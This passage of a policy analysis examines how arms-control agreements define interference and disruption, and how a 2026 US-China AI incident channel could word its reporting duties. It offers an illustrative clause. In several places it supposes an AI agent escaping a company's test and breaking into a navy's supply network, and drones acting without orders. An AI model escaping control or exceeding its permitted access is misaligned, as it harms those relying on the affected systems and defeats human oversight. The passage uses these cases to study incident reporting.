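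The agreement leaves "interference" undefined, which would be an advantage when applied to AI-enabled systems because the word can reasonably include false data as well as missing data. If someone had poisoned a warning model's training data so that the model mistook satellites for missiles, A could report signs of interference as soon as it suspected the poisoning.

By giving notice under Article 3, A would tell a rival that A's warning system was not working, which a rival planning an attack would want to know. A government that seriously feared an attack would have the strongest reason to keep quiet. Article 3 is therefore most likely to work when a government is worried by what it sees but still expects an innocent explanation.

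Article 4 removes one source of false alarms by requiring each side to announce planned missile launches that will leave its territory in the direction of the other. Pacific Forum's *Mitigating Miscalculation* (2026), a study of such notices, draws on agreements between the United States and China, Russia and China, and India and Pakistan, among others. It notes that research specifically on launch notices is relatively rare.

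The 1971 agreement relies on the hotline between Washington and Moscow for urgent messages. Russia Matters' *U.S.-Russian and Multilateral Agreements to Prevent War* says that President Obama used it in October 2016 to warn President Putin against using hackers to disrupt the American election. That message fits none of the categories in the 1971 agreement, which suggests that the hotline can be useful for events the agreement's drafters did not foresee.

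The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which the two countries agreed to set up in 1987, have been similarly flexible. In *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers*, Gottemoeller and Zhukov (2023) report that the centers sometimes send messages unrelated to any treaty, and that people at both ends test the line every two hours. They argue that the centers have been valuable in reducing the risk of unintended escalation, but concede that their contribution is hard to measure. The contribution of the 1971 agreement is also hard to measure, because nobody can count wars that did not happen, and there is little public evidence of how often either side has sent a notice under Article 2 or 3.

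### Entering a rival's territory by mistake

The 1971 agreement covers only events that could lead to nuclear war. In the 1980s, American and Soviet forces also met at sea, in the air and along borders, where a smaller mistake could get people killed. According to CISAC's *Reducing the Risk of Dangerous Military Activities*, the two countries' 1989 agreement on such encounters was the first for which military officers led the negotiations. Their leadership may explain why it includes radio frequencies and a table of phrases for pilots and ships' crews.

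The United Nations' text of the *Agreement on the prevention of dangerous military activities* (1990) lists four activities that each side must take measures to prevent. They count only when the two forces are operating close to each other in peacetime:

- entering the other side's territory unintentionally or because of force majeure, meaning circumstances beyond the crew's control;
- using a laser in a way that could harm the other side's personnel or damage its equipment;
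- hampering the other side's activities in a way that could cause such harm, inside a "Special Caution Area" that both have agreed on;
- interfering with the other side's command and control networks in a way that could cause such harm.

Intent is part of the definition only in the first activity, which covers unintentional entry but not deliberate entry. Deliberately sending troops over a border was already a serious matter under other rules, and the two militaries had little need for a procedure to help those troops return. For a crew that has crossed by mistake, the agreement is mainly a source of help.

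Under Annex 2, a crew in a case of force majeure must keep trying to contact the other side, since it normally knows that it is in trouble. A crew that has strayed may not know where it is, so the country it is entering must make contact. That country's forces must warn the crew, try to find out the reasons for its actions, and suggest how to avoid crossing the border or offer help. A crew that has already crossed must either leave or go to a place the host country chooses. If it goes there, the hosts must look after the crew, protect and help repair its equipment, and let it contact its own defense attaché or consulate.

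An agreed statement attached to the agreement adds that these procedures apply whether or not the host country knows the circumstances of the entry. But the agreement also preserves the right of self-defense, so a commander who believes that an aircraft has come to attack can still fire at it. The procedures make it more likely that someone will make contact before anyone fires, but the commander may still have to guess why the aircraft is there.

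These rules depend on someone on board answering the radio. If they had bound India and Pakistan in 2022, Pakistani controllers could have called the incoming missile on the emergency frequency but would have received no reply. The Ukrainian drones that hit the Latvian fuel depot would not have answered either. The wording may not even cover drones, because it refers to entry by "personnel and equipment" and a drone's operators do not cross the border. A similar text for uncrewed systems would have to name a unit on the ground that the other side can contact in time.

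### Command networks and the test of possible harm

The clause on command and control networks is the closest precedent for a definition of disruption. It defines interference as actions that "hamper, interrupt or limit the operation" of the signals and transmission systems through which a military controls its personnel and equipment. The definition does not refer to intent, duration or permanent damage. Interference becomes a dangerous activity if it "could cause harm to personnel or damage to equipment".

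Suppose the patrol drone's video drowns out the frigate's radio link, as in the earlier example. Under Article VI, the frigate's officers may inform A's forces if they believe that those forces are causing the interference and that it could do harm. If A's forces establish that the drone is the source, they must act quickly to end the interference.

No one has to say whether A meant to block the link. A can change the drone's channel and report that the problem is over. An officer who had been jamming the frigate on purpose could do the same without confessing or losing face. This would frustrate anyone who wanted to punish the officer, but it would restore the frigate's radio.

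The test also relies on facts that are easier for B to obtain than evidence of intent. The likely consequences of losing the link depend on what the frigate uses it for, which B knows. B could exaggerate the danger, and might not want to reveal that the link carries missile warnings, but a commander can say "this is putting my ship at risk" without giving away much.

Because of the word "could", the clause can apply before an accident happens. On the most natural reading, though, the potential harm has to be physical. If the frigate loses a link that carries only supply orders, its crew is probably in no danger and the clause would not apply, but cutting that link would be a disruption of function under Sisson's categories. The 1989 text leaves out many such disruptions. This keeps the parties from radioing each other with trivial complaints, but it also excludes interference that is politically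 alarming but does no physical harm.

The clause is weaker than the one on lasers in a few respects. A crew that believes somebody is using a dangerous laser against it "shall immediately attempt" to make contact, whereas a crew that detects interference with its network "may" do so. Article VI also lacks the laser article's requirement that the side receiving a complaint investigate it, although the annex includes a signal for asking the recipient to investigate and, as appropriate, stop the cause of the interference. A navy that wanted to avoid responsibility could take a long time to "establish" that its own drone had caused the interference.

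Several other gaps would matter more for AI-enabled systems. "Hamper, interrupt or limit" describes a link that carries less than it should. A link that transmits false ship positions without error is still operating, so falsified data may fall outside the definition. "Equipment" means ships, aircraft and ground hardware, and the definition of aircraft excludes spacecraft. It is unclear whether erasing the software in a ship's radar would count as damaging equipment. People argued at length over a similar question in the Viasat case.

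The agreement applies only in peacetime and only when the forces are near each other, so it does not cover a hacker who disables a frigate's network from another continent. It also does not cover intelligence agencies outside the armed forces, since it applies only to people who serve in those forces or work for them.

Little is publicly known about how the agreement has worked. It entered into force on 1 January 1990 and created a Joint Military Commission, which was to meet at least once a year to consider compliance and possible improvements. Public accounts cover the agreement's wording in detail but contain very little about those meetings, and there is no well-known case of a commander invoking the clause on command networks. The clause may have discouraged interference, crews may have settled their complaints by radio without anyone publishing the records, or nobody may have used the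 clause.

The clause has nevertheless had some influence. The European Leadership Network's *Avoiding and Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro Atlantic Area* (2016) compares several agreements on military incidents and finds that others of this type closely follow the 1989 wording. A legal study of computer network attack in the National Security Archive gives the agreement its own section. A commentary for Russia Matters suggests that the United States and Russia use the clause as a starting point for preventing cyber incidents that could lead to an accidental war. The suggestion is sensible, but without the proximity requirement the clause would be a much broader promise, which the two militaries might not have accepted. There is no public record of the clause's results, so its reputation rests on its drafting.

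### Two definitions of force against a satellite

Russia and China took a different approach in space. On 12 February 2008 they submitted a draft treaty to the Conference on Disarmament, a 65-member negotiating body in Geneva. The draft would have banned weapons in outer space, as well as the use or threat of force against objects there. The American response, published as the Conference on Disarmament's *Analysis of a Draft Treaty on Prevention of the Placement of Weapons* (2008), quotes the official definition of force. It covers "any hostile actions" against space objects, including actions aimed at:

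- destroying them;
- damaging them;
- "temporarily or permanently disrupting their normal functioning";
- deliberately changing their orbits.

The definition thus includes both halves of Sisson's distinction and treats them alike. It covers temporary as well as permanent disruption, so the length of an outage is irrelevant. The Americans concluded that it covered jamming radio signals and dazzling optical sensors, and called this a significant departure from a 2002 outline by Russia, China and five other countries.

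The second version, the Conference on Disarmament's *Draft Treaty on the Prevention of the Placement of Weapons* (2014), defines force as "any action intended to inflict damage" on a space object under another state's jurisdiction or control. It omits the first version's mention of disruption, its reference to orbits and the words "temporarily or permanently". The draft does not define damage.

The table applies both definitions to invented events, assuming that no country is acting in self-defense.

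| Event | 2008 draft | 2014 draft |
|---|---|---|
| **A hostile ground station jams a foreign satellite for an hour** | Force | Probably not force, because nobody intends damage |
| **A laser burns out a foreign satellite's camera on purpose** | Force | Force |
| **A spacecraft deliberately pushes a foreign satellite into another orbit without harming it** | Force | Doubtful |
| **A hostile intruder makes a navigation satellite send false positions** | Force, as disruption of its normal functioning | Doubtful |
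| **An operator's mistake causes a collision** | Not force | Not force |
| **A missile destroys the launching country's own satellite in a test** | Not force, on the American reading | Not force |

Under the 2014 wording, intent matters more than the result. A missile fired at a foreign satellite is a use of force even if it misses. But if a crew means only to dazzle a camera and ruins it by setting the laser too high, that is not a use of force. The country responsible may still have to pay for the camera, because the draft refers to the 1972 convention on liability for damage caused by space objects. That convention makes a country liable for damage in orbit if it was at fault, and carelessness can be enough.

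*Russia and China table new draft treaty to prevent weapons in space* (Gandenberger, 2014) reports that Ambassador Borodavkin of Russia said comments on the first draft had shaped the second. Gandenberger describes the definition of force as "slightly amended", which understates the change. The drafters may have removed disruption from the definition to satisfy critics, or to keep their own jammers out of the treaty. The new wording fits the distinction Chinese military writers draw between soft kill and hard destruction, although there is no evidence that the drafters had it in mind.

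Both drafts do include disruption in their definition of a weapon in outer space, which covers devices produced or converted to "destroy, damage or disrupt the normal functioning" of objects, among other purposes. A satellite built to jam other satellites would therefore be a weapon, and no party could put it in orbit. The 2014 text would probably permit a party to use an identical jammer from the ground. Because "disrupt" appears in one definition and not in the other, a reader could reasonably conclude that the drafters left it out on purpose.

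The words "produced or converted" also bring in intent. Su (2015), in *Space Arms Control*, explains that they cover purpose-built weapons and civilian satellites adapted for hostile use. But a spacecraft's purpose can be hard to see. The Arms Control Association reports the American objection that a vehicle for repairing satellites could also damage or disable them. Software would raise the same problem, because an update might turn a communications program into a jammer without any visible change.

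Translation complicates matters slightly further. The official English text of 2008 has "disrupting", while an unofficial version in the Acronym Institute's *Draft Text on the Placement of Weapons in Outer Space* (2008) has "injuring normal functioning", which sounds closer to damage. The UN's English text of the 2014 draft uses "destroy" in its definition of a weapon, while the version from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs uses "eliminate". The finished treaty was to have six equally authentic language versions. An American and Chinese text would need only two, but Sisson's categories depend on the same words that these versions translate differently.

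### What the United States objected to

The United States rejected both drafts. Its most persistent objection was that nobody could check compliance, rather than how the drafts defined force. The 2008 draft left verification to a possible later protocol, and the 2014 draft recognized the need for verification but also deferred it. According to the American paper of 2008, Russian officials had acknowledged in informal discussions the year before that verifying a ban on anti-satellite weapons was unrealistic.

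In a presentation defending the draft, Liu argues that a treaty can do without verification, citing the 1967 Outer Space Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention. The Biological Weapons Convention is an awkward example, because the Soviet Union ran a large secret biological weapons program after joining it.

The Americans also complained that the draft treaty would not restrict ground-based weapons. A country could still build and deploy missiles, lasers and jammers for use against satellites, as long as it did not put them in orbit. It could also test them on its own satellites. On the American reading, the first draft would have permitted China's test of January 2007, in which a missile destroyed a Chinese weather satellite, because its definition of force covered only "hostile" actions. The Space Review's *The 2014 PPWT* makes much the same criticism of the second draft. It adds that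 the draft overlooks lasers that can disable a satellite temporarily or permanently. The draft does not ban possessing such lasers, but deliberately using one to damage a foreign satellite would be force under the 2014 definition.

Both drafts preserve the right of self-defense. The Americans asked whether a country that claimed to be defending itself could destroy a satellite, or temporarily disable it, and still comply. They thought the drafts could be read as allowing this. The question is relevant to any definition of intentional disruption because, on that reading, the parties could agree that an act was intentional and still disagree about whether it was a violation.

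The 2014 draft did answer one objection from the Americans, who had asked whether developing an anti-satellite weapon or flying close to another country's satellite would count as a threat of force. It limits a threat to a clear expression, "in written, oral or any other form", of the intention to use force. That would exclude most weapons development, but a country could still express that intention by flying close to another's satellite.

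The United States still opposed the new version. In September 2014 Robert Wood, the American representative in Geneva, called it "fundamentally flawed", SpaceNews reported. Four years later another American official called it "hollow and hypocritical", according to AFP's *US dismisses 'hypocritical' draft space weapons treaty* (2018). The conference works by consensus, so American opposition left the draft with poor prospects, as Su observes.

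In its 2008 paper, the United States said it had argued for nearly three decades that no ban on space weapons or on ground-based anti-satellite systems could be effectively verified. It also said that new limits on American space systems were not in the national interest. Better definitions would not have overcome either objection. The drafts do show how deleting a few words can change whether jamming is covered.

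### A pledge about tests that other countries can see

The United States later adopted a much narrower restriction. In April 2022, five months after a Russian missile broke up one of Russia's own satellites, Vice President Kamala Harris announced that the United States would no longer conduct destructive tests of direct-ascent anti-satellite missiles, which fly straight from the Earth's surface to their target. That December, the UN General Assembly voted 155 to 9 to call on all countries to make the same commitment. Russia and China voted against.

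The pledge needs no definition of hostility or disruption. Other countries can detect the launch and track the debris for years. The pledge applies regardless of who owns the satellite, so it covers the tests that both versions of the draft treaty would have permitted.

The pledge gains this clarity by leaving out nearly everything that Sisson means by disruption. A country could repeatedly jam, dazzle or hack a satellite and keep the pledge, because none of these acts is a missile test or creates debris. It could even destroy a satellite with a laser or another spacecraft. The pledge also covers only tests, so a country that makes it has not promised to refrain from shooting down an enemy's satellite in a war.

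The word "test" also reintroduces some dependence on intent. Eight days after Russia and China submitted their first draft in 2008, an American missile destroyed a failing US satellite. The US government said it did this to protect people on the ground from the satellite's toxic fuel. Other countries could see the explosion, but whether it was a test, a safety measure or both depended on the government's intent. A pledge not to destroy satellites with missiles for any reason would have closed this gap, but it would also have forbidden such strikes in real emergencies.

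The wider debate has continued since the pledge. VCDNP's *The History of PAROS* (2025), an account of UN efforts to prevent an arms race in space, shows another round of talks running from 2025 to 2028.

### The drafting choices compared

| Text | Trigger | Role of intent | Role of permanence | Means of checking | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1971 agreement** | An unexplained nuclear incident, or signs of interference with missile warning, that could lead to nuclear war | None needed for a report | None | Messages and consultations | In force from signature, with no end date |
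| **1989 clause on command networks** | Interference that could harm people or damage equipment | None | None | Exchanges of information and a joint commission | In force from 1990, with little public record of use |
| **2008 draft space treaty** | Hostile action against a space object | Central | None, because temporary disruption counts too | Consultations, with verification possibly to follow | Rejected by the United States |
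| **2014 draft space treaty** | Action intended to damage another country's space object | Central | Unclear, because "damage" has no definition | Consultations, with verification possibly to follow | Rejected by the United States |
| **Pledge on anti-satellite tests** | A destructive missile test | Small, because the launch must be a test | Central | Other countries can track the missile and debris | 155 votes in favor at the UN, with Russia and China opposed |

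Neither of the agreements in the table separates disruption from destruction. The American and Soviet drafters did not need the distinction because they were concerned with what an incident might lead to. A blank radar screen can start a war whether the radar needs a new part or only a restart. Whether the damage is permanent becomes important when states have to assess harm already done, for example to set compensation or decide how strongly to respond.

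Intent is central only in the two drafts that never took effect. This is weak evidence that definitions based on intent are bound to fail, because there are so few texts and the United States also objected to verification. A more persuasive explanation is that the texts require different things of governments. The drafts prohibit an act, so applying the definition means accusing another government of breaking a treaty, and that government has every reason to deny the intent. The agreements of 1971 and 1989 mostly require a message or an end to the interference. A government can comply with either while the two sides still disagree about who was at fault.

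Duties of this kind are easier to accept partly because they require less. A's navy could jam B's frigate every week, stop each time the frigate complained, and still comply with the wording of Article VI. The 1989 agreement also obliges each side to take measures to prevent such interference, but to invoke that duty B would have to argue that A had not tried hard enough to prevent the jamming. After several weeks, B would want a text that let it say the jamming was deliberate.

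## The 2026 US-China incident channel and what its text could say

In September 2026 the American and Chinese governments agreed to set up a channel for alerting each other to incidents involving AI. This makes the problem of definitions practical, because someone on duty will have to decide whether to report an event. Neither government has publicly defined "incident", and it is uncertain whether they intend the channel to cover military systems.

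### From Beijing to Shenzhen

The channel grew out of a year of meetings between Presidents Trump and Xi. At the first, in Beijing in May, they agreed to build what the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) calls a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". In *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, Zongyuan Zoe Liu (2026) compared the two governments' accounts and found that they meant different things by the phrase. Liu calls the result "a mutually useful ambiguity", in which Washington presented a set of deals and Beijing a doctrine.

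It is less clear what the leaders agreed about AI in May. According to a commentary from Fudan University (2026), the visit moved AI into a more pragmatic framework for talks. In July a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson referred to an "important consensus" between the leaders on AI, but Global Times' *China ready to work with US to deliver on leaders’ AI consensus* (2026) gives no details.

The September results were more concrete. Shortly before Xi's visit to Washington, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York. Lonergan reports that American officials there proposed a way for the two countries to notify each other of AI-related national security incidents. *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called that round's AI talks the first of their kind and placed them under the two countries' trade consultations.

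*Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) points out that the presidents finished their summit without a formal AI agreement. Each government published its own list of results. In the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), the two countries establish a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", with the next exchange "by November 2026", and agree to create a channel for "SI incidents". The Chinese list, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), has an "AI Dialogue", an exchange "in November 2026" and a channel for "AI incidents".

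The two names refer to the same technology. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) explains that Trump began using "super intelligence" because he disliked the word "AI". But researchers have long used "superintelligence" for systems that far surpass human abilities. A Chinese official who read the American text in that sense would not expect a message about a patrol drone that had misidentified a ship. A translator's note could easily fix this, but "incident" would still be undefined.

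The public record does not show whether the November exchange took place. On 10 November Bessent said that the leaders' next meeting would advance the dialogue, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later the talks were still pending, and EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that nobody had announced who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety risks, but mentions neither the channel nor a session of the dialogue. The leaders evidently discussed AI in November, and the governments may count that as the exchange.

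Bessent reported a different result on AI. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026) quotes him telling an interviewer that the presidents had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". Later in the interview he said "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first wording would cover even a drone choosing its own radio channel, while the second would cover little that falls short of an attack. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how the understanding will work.

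The broader version could discourage incident reports. If country A has promised that a human takes part in every military decision, it can't report that its drone acted without orders without also admitting that it broke the promise. A would then have a reason to keep quiet about the events that B most needs to hear about.

### Whether military incidents count

Most of the evidence suggests that the two governments had civilian AI mainly in mind. The Chinese list includes the AI channel among its eight numbered results. A separate paragraph covers the two militaries, which agree to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". Bessent, the American official in charge, runs the Treasury rather than the Pentagon. In his speech of 10 November, he spoke of testing advanced models before release, and EconoTimes says each side would warn the other about serious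 incidents involving "its models".

Still, neither text excludes military incidents, and Lonergan's phrase "national security incidents" would naturally include some. A strict division between military and civilian incidents would be hard to maintain, because the Maven targeting system used by American forces drew on a commercial language model, and an AI agent that escaped from a company's test could easily end up in a navy's supply network.

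If "its models" is an accurate guide, each side would warn the other only when its own AI went wrong. A government that noticed something strange but did not know whose system was responsible would have no clear reason to use the channel, even though an early message would be most useful then. The 1971 agreement between Washington and Moscow covered that situation by requiring each side to report signs of interference with its warning systems.

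The two governments may have different kinds of harm in mind. Lonergan notes that China considers the security risks AI poses to the regime and the Communist Party as well as to international security. A Chinese official might therefore count a chatbot's spreading of politically damaging material as an AI incident, while an American official would probably call it speech. There is no sign that China has asked to include such cases, but a channel that doesn't define "incident" could cover them.

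The military memorandum would be a more natural place to cover accidents between armed forces. In mid-November the Russian magazine *Profile*, citing the South China Morning Post, reported that disagreements within the US administration were slowing the negotiations. The two sides had hoped to finish before the Shenzhen meeting, and the Chinese account of that meeting does not mention the memorandum.

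### A standing dialogue with definitions first

Sarah Godek and Karson Elmgren of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American research organization, have proposed a more permanent arrangement. Through their "AI Risk and Incident Dialogue", the two governments would develop shared definitions and taxonomies, exchange information routinely, set up notification procedures, and review incidents. A coordinating group would oversee specialist subgroups, and the governments would introduce the structure in phases.

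Godek and Elmgren want technical officials, industry representatives and cybersecurity specialists to take part, on both military and civilian questions. This is sensible because diplomats cannot explain why a model failed, and the engineers who understand the failure may work for a company. For "military AI issues in the physical world", they would adapt existing defense channels, including the direct telephone link between the two defense ministries.

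The words "physical world" could make some incidents hard to classify. In the earlier example, an escaped AI agent breaks into a supply network and stops deliveries to B's navy for two days. The agent acts by digital means, but the victim is military and a ship is left without fuel. Under the proposed structure, staff might spend the first few hours deciding which subgroup should take the call. A single duty desk that accepted every message and sorted them later would avoid this delay.

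Putting definitions first is also risky. American and Chinese experts spent years on their glossaries and still produced separate ones, even though no government's interests depended on the wording. If notification had to wait until officials agreed on shared definitions, the channel might go unused for a long time. Godek and Elmgren are right that both sides need shared terms, but the governments could start with a provisional threshold for sending a message and improve the terms as they gained experience with real incidents.

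### What the maritime talks have achieved

Godek and Elmgren base their design on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, which the American and Chinese defense ministries signed in January 1998. It created regular meetings at which officers discuss safety at sea and in the air. Godek and Elmgren conclude from this and similar arrangements that the two countries can sustain a dialogue if meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see some value in attending.

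The talks have lasted for more than a quarter of a century, an achievement given the state of relations, but their record in a crisis is poor. On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter and an American surveillance aircraft collided near the Chinese island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died. The American aircraft made an emergency landing, and China held its crew of 24 for 11 days. Each government blamed the other's pilot. Diplomats negotiated the crew's release, and the officers in the maritime talks took up the collision only months later, under an agreement that scheduled meetings but gave them no way to manage an emergency.

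Political disputes can also stop the meetings. China cancelled them in August 2022 to protest a visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, and they did not resume until April 2024. The Pentagon counted more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of American aircraft between the autumns of 2021 and 2023, more than in the previous ten years. The increase began before the suspension, so the suspension cannot fully explain it. But the two militaries lost a forum for discussing dangerous flying while risky intercepts were unusually frequent.

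American and Chinese forces have not had a fatal collision since 2001. The talks may have helped, as may luck and the skill of individual pilots, but no one can separate their effects.

The arrangement has not resolved a disagreement over where military surveillance is lawful. The United States considers it lawful beyond a country's territorial waters, which extend 12 nautical miles from the coast. China objects to it throughout its exclusive economic zone, which can extend 200 nautical miles. Officers on one side can therefore describe a flight as routine while officers on the other call it a provocation. They have still been able to discuss safe distances and radio calls, because two pilots can agree not to collide without agreeing on which of them has a right to be there. This is a hopeful precedent for an AI channel, and it suggests that officials should discuss how to behave without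 first trying to settle every definition.

### Why compliance is so hard to check

Lonergan would judge the new dialogue and channel as confidence-building measures. In Lonergan's view, they are not arms control because they do not restrain either country's AI development, change the balance of power, or include any means of enforcement or verification.

This is the right standard, since it would be unfair to call the channel a failure merely because China and the United States went on building autonomous drones. Under this standard, a definition also has to do less, because it would determine only when one side calls the other.

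Lonergan's standard also fits Colin Kahl's doubts about verifying anything stronger. Kahl argues that military AI is hard to distinguish from both civilian AI and military equipment that does not use AI. A model that finds fishing boats in satellite images can find frigates with little change, and a drone that steers itself may look exactly like one flown remotely by a pilot.

Limits on missiles were easier to verify than limits on autonomous drones would be, because satellites could count silos and inspectors could measure a missile without learning how to defeat it. An inspector who wanted to know whether a drone could choose its own targets would have to examine its software, and perhaps its trained model. The examination would reveal which features the model uses to recognize a ship, and therefore what sort of painted panels might fool it. The drone's owner could also install different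 software soon after the inspector left.

Governments would therefore struggle to verify a promise not to use AI for some military purpose, and a duty to report incidents raises a milder version of the same problem. If B's frigate loses its radio link, B may not know whether A's drone overhead has an AI model on board. If the duty covered only proven AI incidents, B would have to wait for information that only A can supply, so suspicion has to be enough to trigger a report.

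### Logs that the other side can trust

After the first message, both sides would need the error logs and technical checks that Sun Chenghao proposes, though the logs would be weak evidence if the side that keeps them could rewrite them.

A hash function, a standard tool from computer security, could reduce this weakness. It turns a file of any length into a short string of characters, often 64 of them. Changing a single word in the file produces a completely different string, and nobody can work backwards from the string to the file. Every night A could send B the string for that day's drone logs, which would tell B nothing about their contents. After an incident, A could hand over the relevant log, and B could run the same function on it. A matching string would show that A had not altered the log since that night. If A hashed each minute of a log separately, it would have to reveal only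 the minutes in dispute.

The method proves that a file has not changed, but not that it was accurate to begin with. This matters most for a planned attack, because a government that intends to jam a frigate can prepare a false log in advance. The log would have to match what B's radar and radio receivers recorded, and the government would not know exactly what they would pick up, though a careful attacker might manage it. The method works better against excuses invented after the incident, which are probably more common.

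### An illustrative clause

The following illustrative text shows how short a usable definition could be. No government or expert group has proposed it.

> **Illustrative clause**
>
> 1. Each Party shall notify the other as soon as it learns of an event if (a) it has reason to believe that the event involves both Parties; (b) the event has killed or injured people, or stopped, weakened or falsified a function of a military or civilian system, or could plausibly have done so; and (c) it knows or suspects that an AI-enabled system caused the event, contributed to it or was its target. The Party shall not wait to establish the cause.
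> 2. The Party that has lost a function shall name it and grade the loss by the time a reasonably prepared operator would need to restore it, including any time for which the interference continues: up to one hour (grade 1), up to three days (grade 2), up to 30 days (grade 3), or more than 30 days or never (grade 4). It shall record deaths and injuries separately.
> 3. The Party whose forces or systems caused the event shall report the cause of each effect as intentional, accidental, unauthorized or unexplained. It shall state whether those who approved the act knew what they were affecting.
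> 4. Each Party shall update its notice after three days, after 30 days, and then every 90 days until it has explained the event. The final update shall describe the precautions the Party took. A correction is not evidence that an earlier notice was dishonest.
> 5. A notice neither admits nor excludes responsibility under international law. No grade or category makes an unlawful act lawful.

The clause does not use the words "disruption" and "destruction", but its grades keep Melanie Sisson's distinction, now based on how much a loss matters in practice. A blown fuse that a sailor replaces in five minutes is grade 1, while three weeks of jamming is grade 3. Because the clause refers to a "reasonably prepared" operator, the grade does not depend on whether a particular victim kept spare parts.

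The word "unexplained" comes from the 1971 agreement, and the test of possible harm is partly based on the 1989 agreement on dangerous military activities. The rest of the clause is a response to the cases. The table rests on the assumptions that the two states in each case had accepted the clause and that somebody suspected AI, even where published accounts do not mention AI.

| Event | Result under the clause |
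|---|---|
| **Viasat, 2022** | Probably a grade 3 loss of internet service, first unexplained, then intentional for Ukrainian modems and accidental for German turbines |
| **Indian missile, 2022** | A notice the same evening because the missile could have killed people, first unexplained, then accidental |
| **Minab, 2026** | Deaths and a grade 4 loss of a school, accidental on officials' account because the attackers did not know what it was |
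| **AI agent in a navy's supply network (invented)** | A grade 2 loss of deliveries, first unexplained, then accidental once A traces the agent to its own test |

The Viasat attack is the hardest case for the clause. A state about to invade its neighbor will not send it a form admitting that it has wiped the modems, so in practice only the victim's half would work. The single word "accidental" also understates the responsibility of an attacker that must have expected to cut off customers abroad. The description of precautions in the final update would partly correct this by showing whether the attacker had tried to limit the damage.

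In the Minab case the same word could offend the families of the dead. Paragraph 3 would at least require the attacker to state that it had meant to destroy the building and had not known it was a school, and paragraph 4 would require it to account for the checks it had skipped. A government under pressure might quote only the first entry in public. The parties could reduce that risk by agreeing to release the whole notice or none of it.

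### False accidents and tolerated attacks

A dishonest government could jam a rival's ship on purpose and report an accident. No wording can prevent this, but a shared record makes the lie harder to repeat. Suppose that A's navy causes one accidental disruption a year on average, and that the accidents are independent of each other. The chance of at least k accidents in a year then follows from the Poisson distribution, a standard formula for counting rare events:

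P(at least k) = 1 − e⁻¹ × (1/0! + 1/1! + … + 1/(k − 1)!)

This gives a probability of about 8 percent for three or more accidents and 0.4 percent for five or more. B might accept A's first explanation, but by the fifth it would have good reason to suspect a deliberate policy.

The calculation has two weaknesses. Neither side knows the true average, and a faulty software update sent to every drone could cause five accidents in a week. B should therefore ask whether the events share a cause that A can name and repair. If A names one and the jamming stops, it becomes believable that the events were accidents. Even if A were lying, it would have to stop the jamming to make the invented fault seem repaired.

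Others might object that the grades would license reversible attacks. A commander who reads that an outage of less than an hour is "grade 1" could conclude that such outages are acceptable and plan attacks to last just under an hour. The disclaimer in paragraph 5 would help lawyers more than it would restrain commanders. The legal threshold for an attack creates the same temptation to stay just below the limit.

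The grade measures how long a function is lost, not how important it is. Ten minutes without missile warning could be far more dangerous than the permanent loss of a weather camera. The clause also attaches no consequence to any grade and requires a notice for all of them, so two large militaries would soon exchange more notices than anyone could read. Negotiators could require notices only above a minimum level of possible harm, but an attacker could then keep the harm below that level. A somewhat crowded channel seems the smaller problem while both sides are still learning what normal interference looks like.

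### Revealing weaknesses, and words that age

Defense ministries would probably object most strongly to paragraph 2. Like the 1971 duty to report interference, it would reveal a weakness to a rival, and it would also reveal how long the repair would take.

The parties could allow the victim to send the bare notice at once and withhold the severity grade until it had restored the function. A would then learn that something had happened near its drone, and could check its transmitters, without learning how badly B was hurt. But A's leaders would know less in the first hour, when they might be wondering how B was likely to react. That drawback is probably acceptable for nuclear command and warning systems, but it may not be for a supply network.

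Paragraph 3 creates a similar problem for the government at fault. If A reports that its model misread a ship in winter light, B learns how to confuse the model next winter, at least until A retrains it. A could describe the cause in general terms at first and give details after the repair, but B would find the vague version less convincing. Any evidence that B could check would also reveal something B could exploit.

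Technical terms in an agreement can also go out of date. The White House adopted a new name for AI in September 2026, and ten years earlier few diplomats would have thought to mention AI agents. The clause limits this problem by describing effects, since the function of a frigate's radio link is to carry messages whatever kind of software blocks it. "AI-enabled system" is the term most likely to become outdated, because almost every military system may eventually fit it. The clause would then cover nearly all interference between the two forces. That might be reasonable, but neither navy would have knowingly agreed to it, so the parties should review the term every year or two.

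### Who could adopt such a text

China says it wants the United Nations to be the main channel for global AI governance. According to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026), the Chinese foreign ministry repeated this position two days after announcing the bilateral channel, while also welcoming talks with Washington. Trump takes nearly the opposite position, and the headline of Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) sums up the difference on the day of the Shenzhen meeting.

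The most developed UN talks concern autonomous weapons. A group of government experts has discussed them in Geneva since 2017 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. The group's latest mandate was to draw up, by consensus, elements of a possible instrument and report to the treaty's review conference, due in November 2026. The talks have not produced a treaty on autonomous weapons.

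Even if the Geneva talks succeed, they will cover only part of the subject, because they concern weapons that select and attack targets. A drone that accidentally jams a radio would probably fall outside them, as would software that recommends targets to people. The talks also work by consensus, so any member can block a text. Other multilateral efforts have not brought in the United States and China either. At a summit on military AI in Spain in February 2026, 35 of the 85 governments present endorsed a declaration, and neither country was among them.

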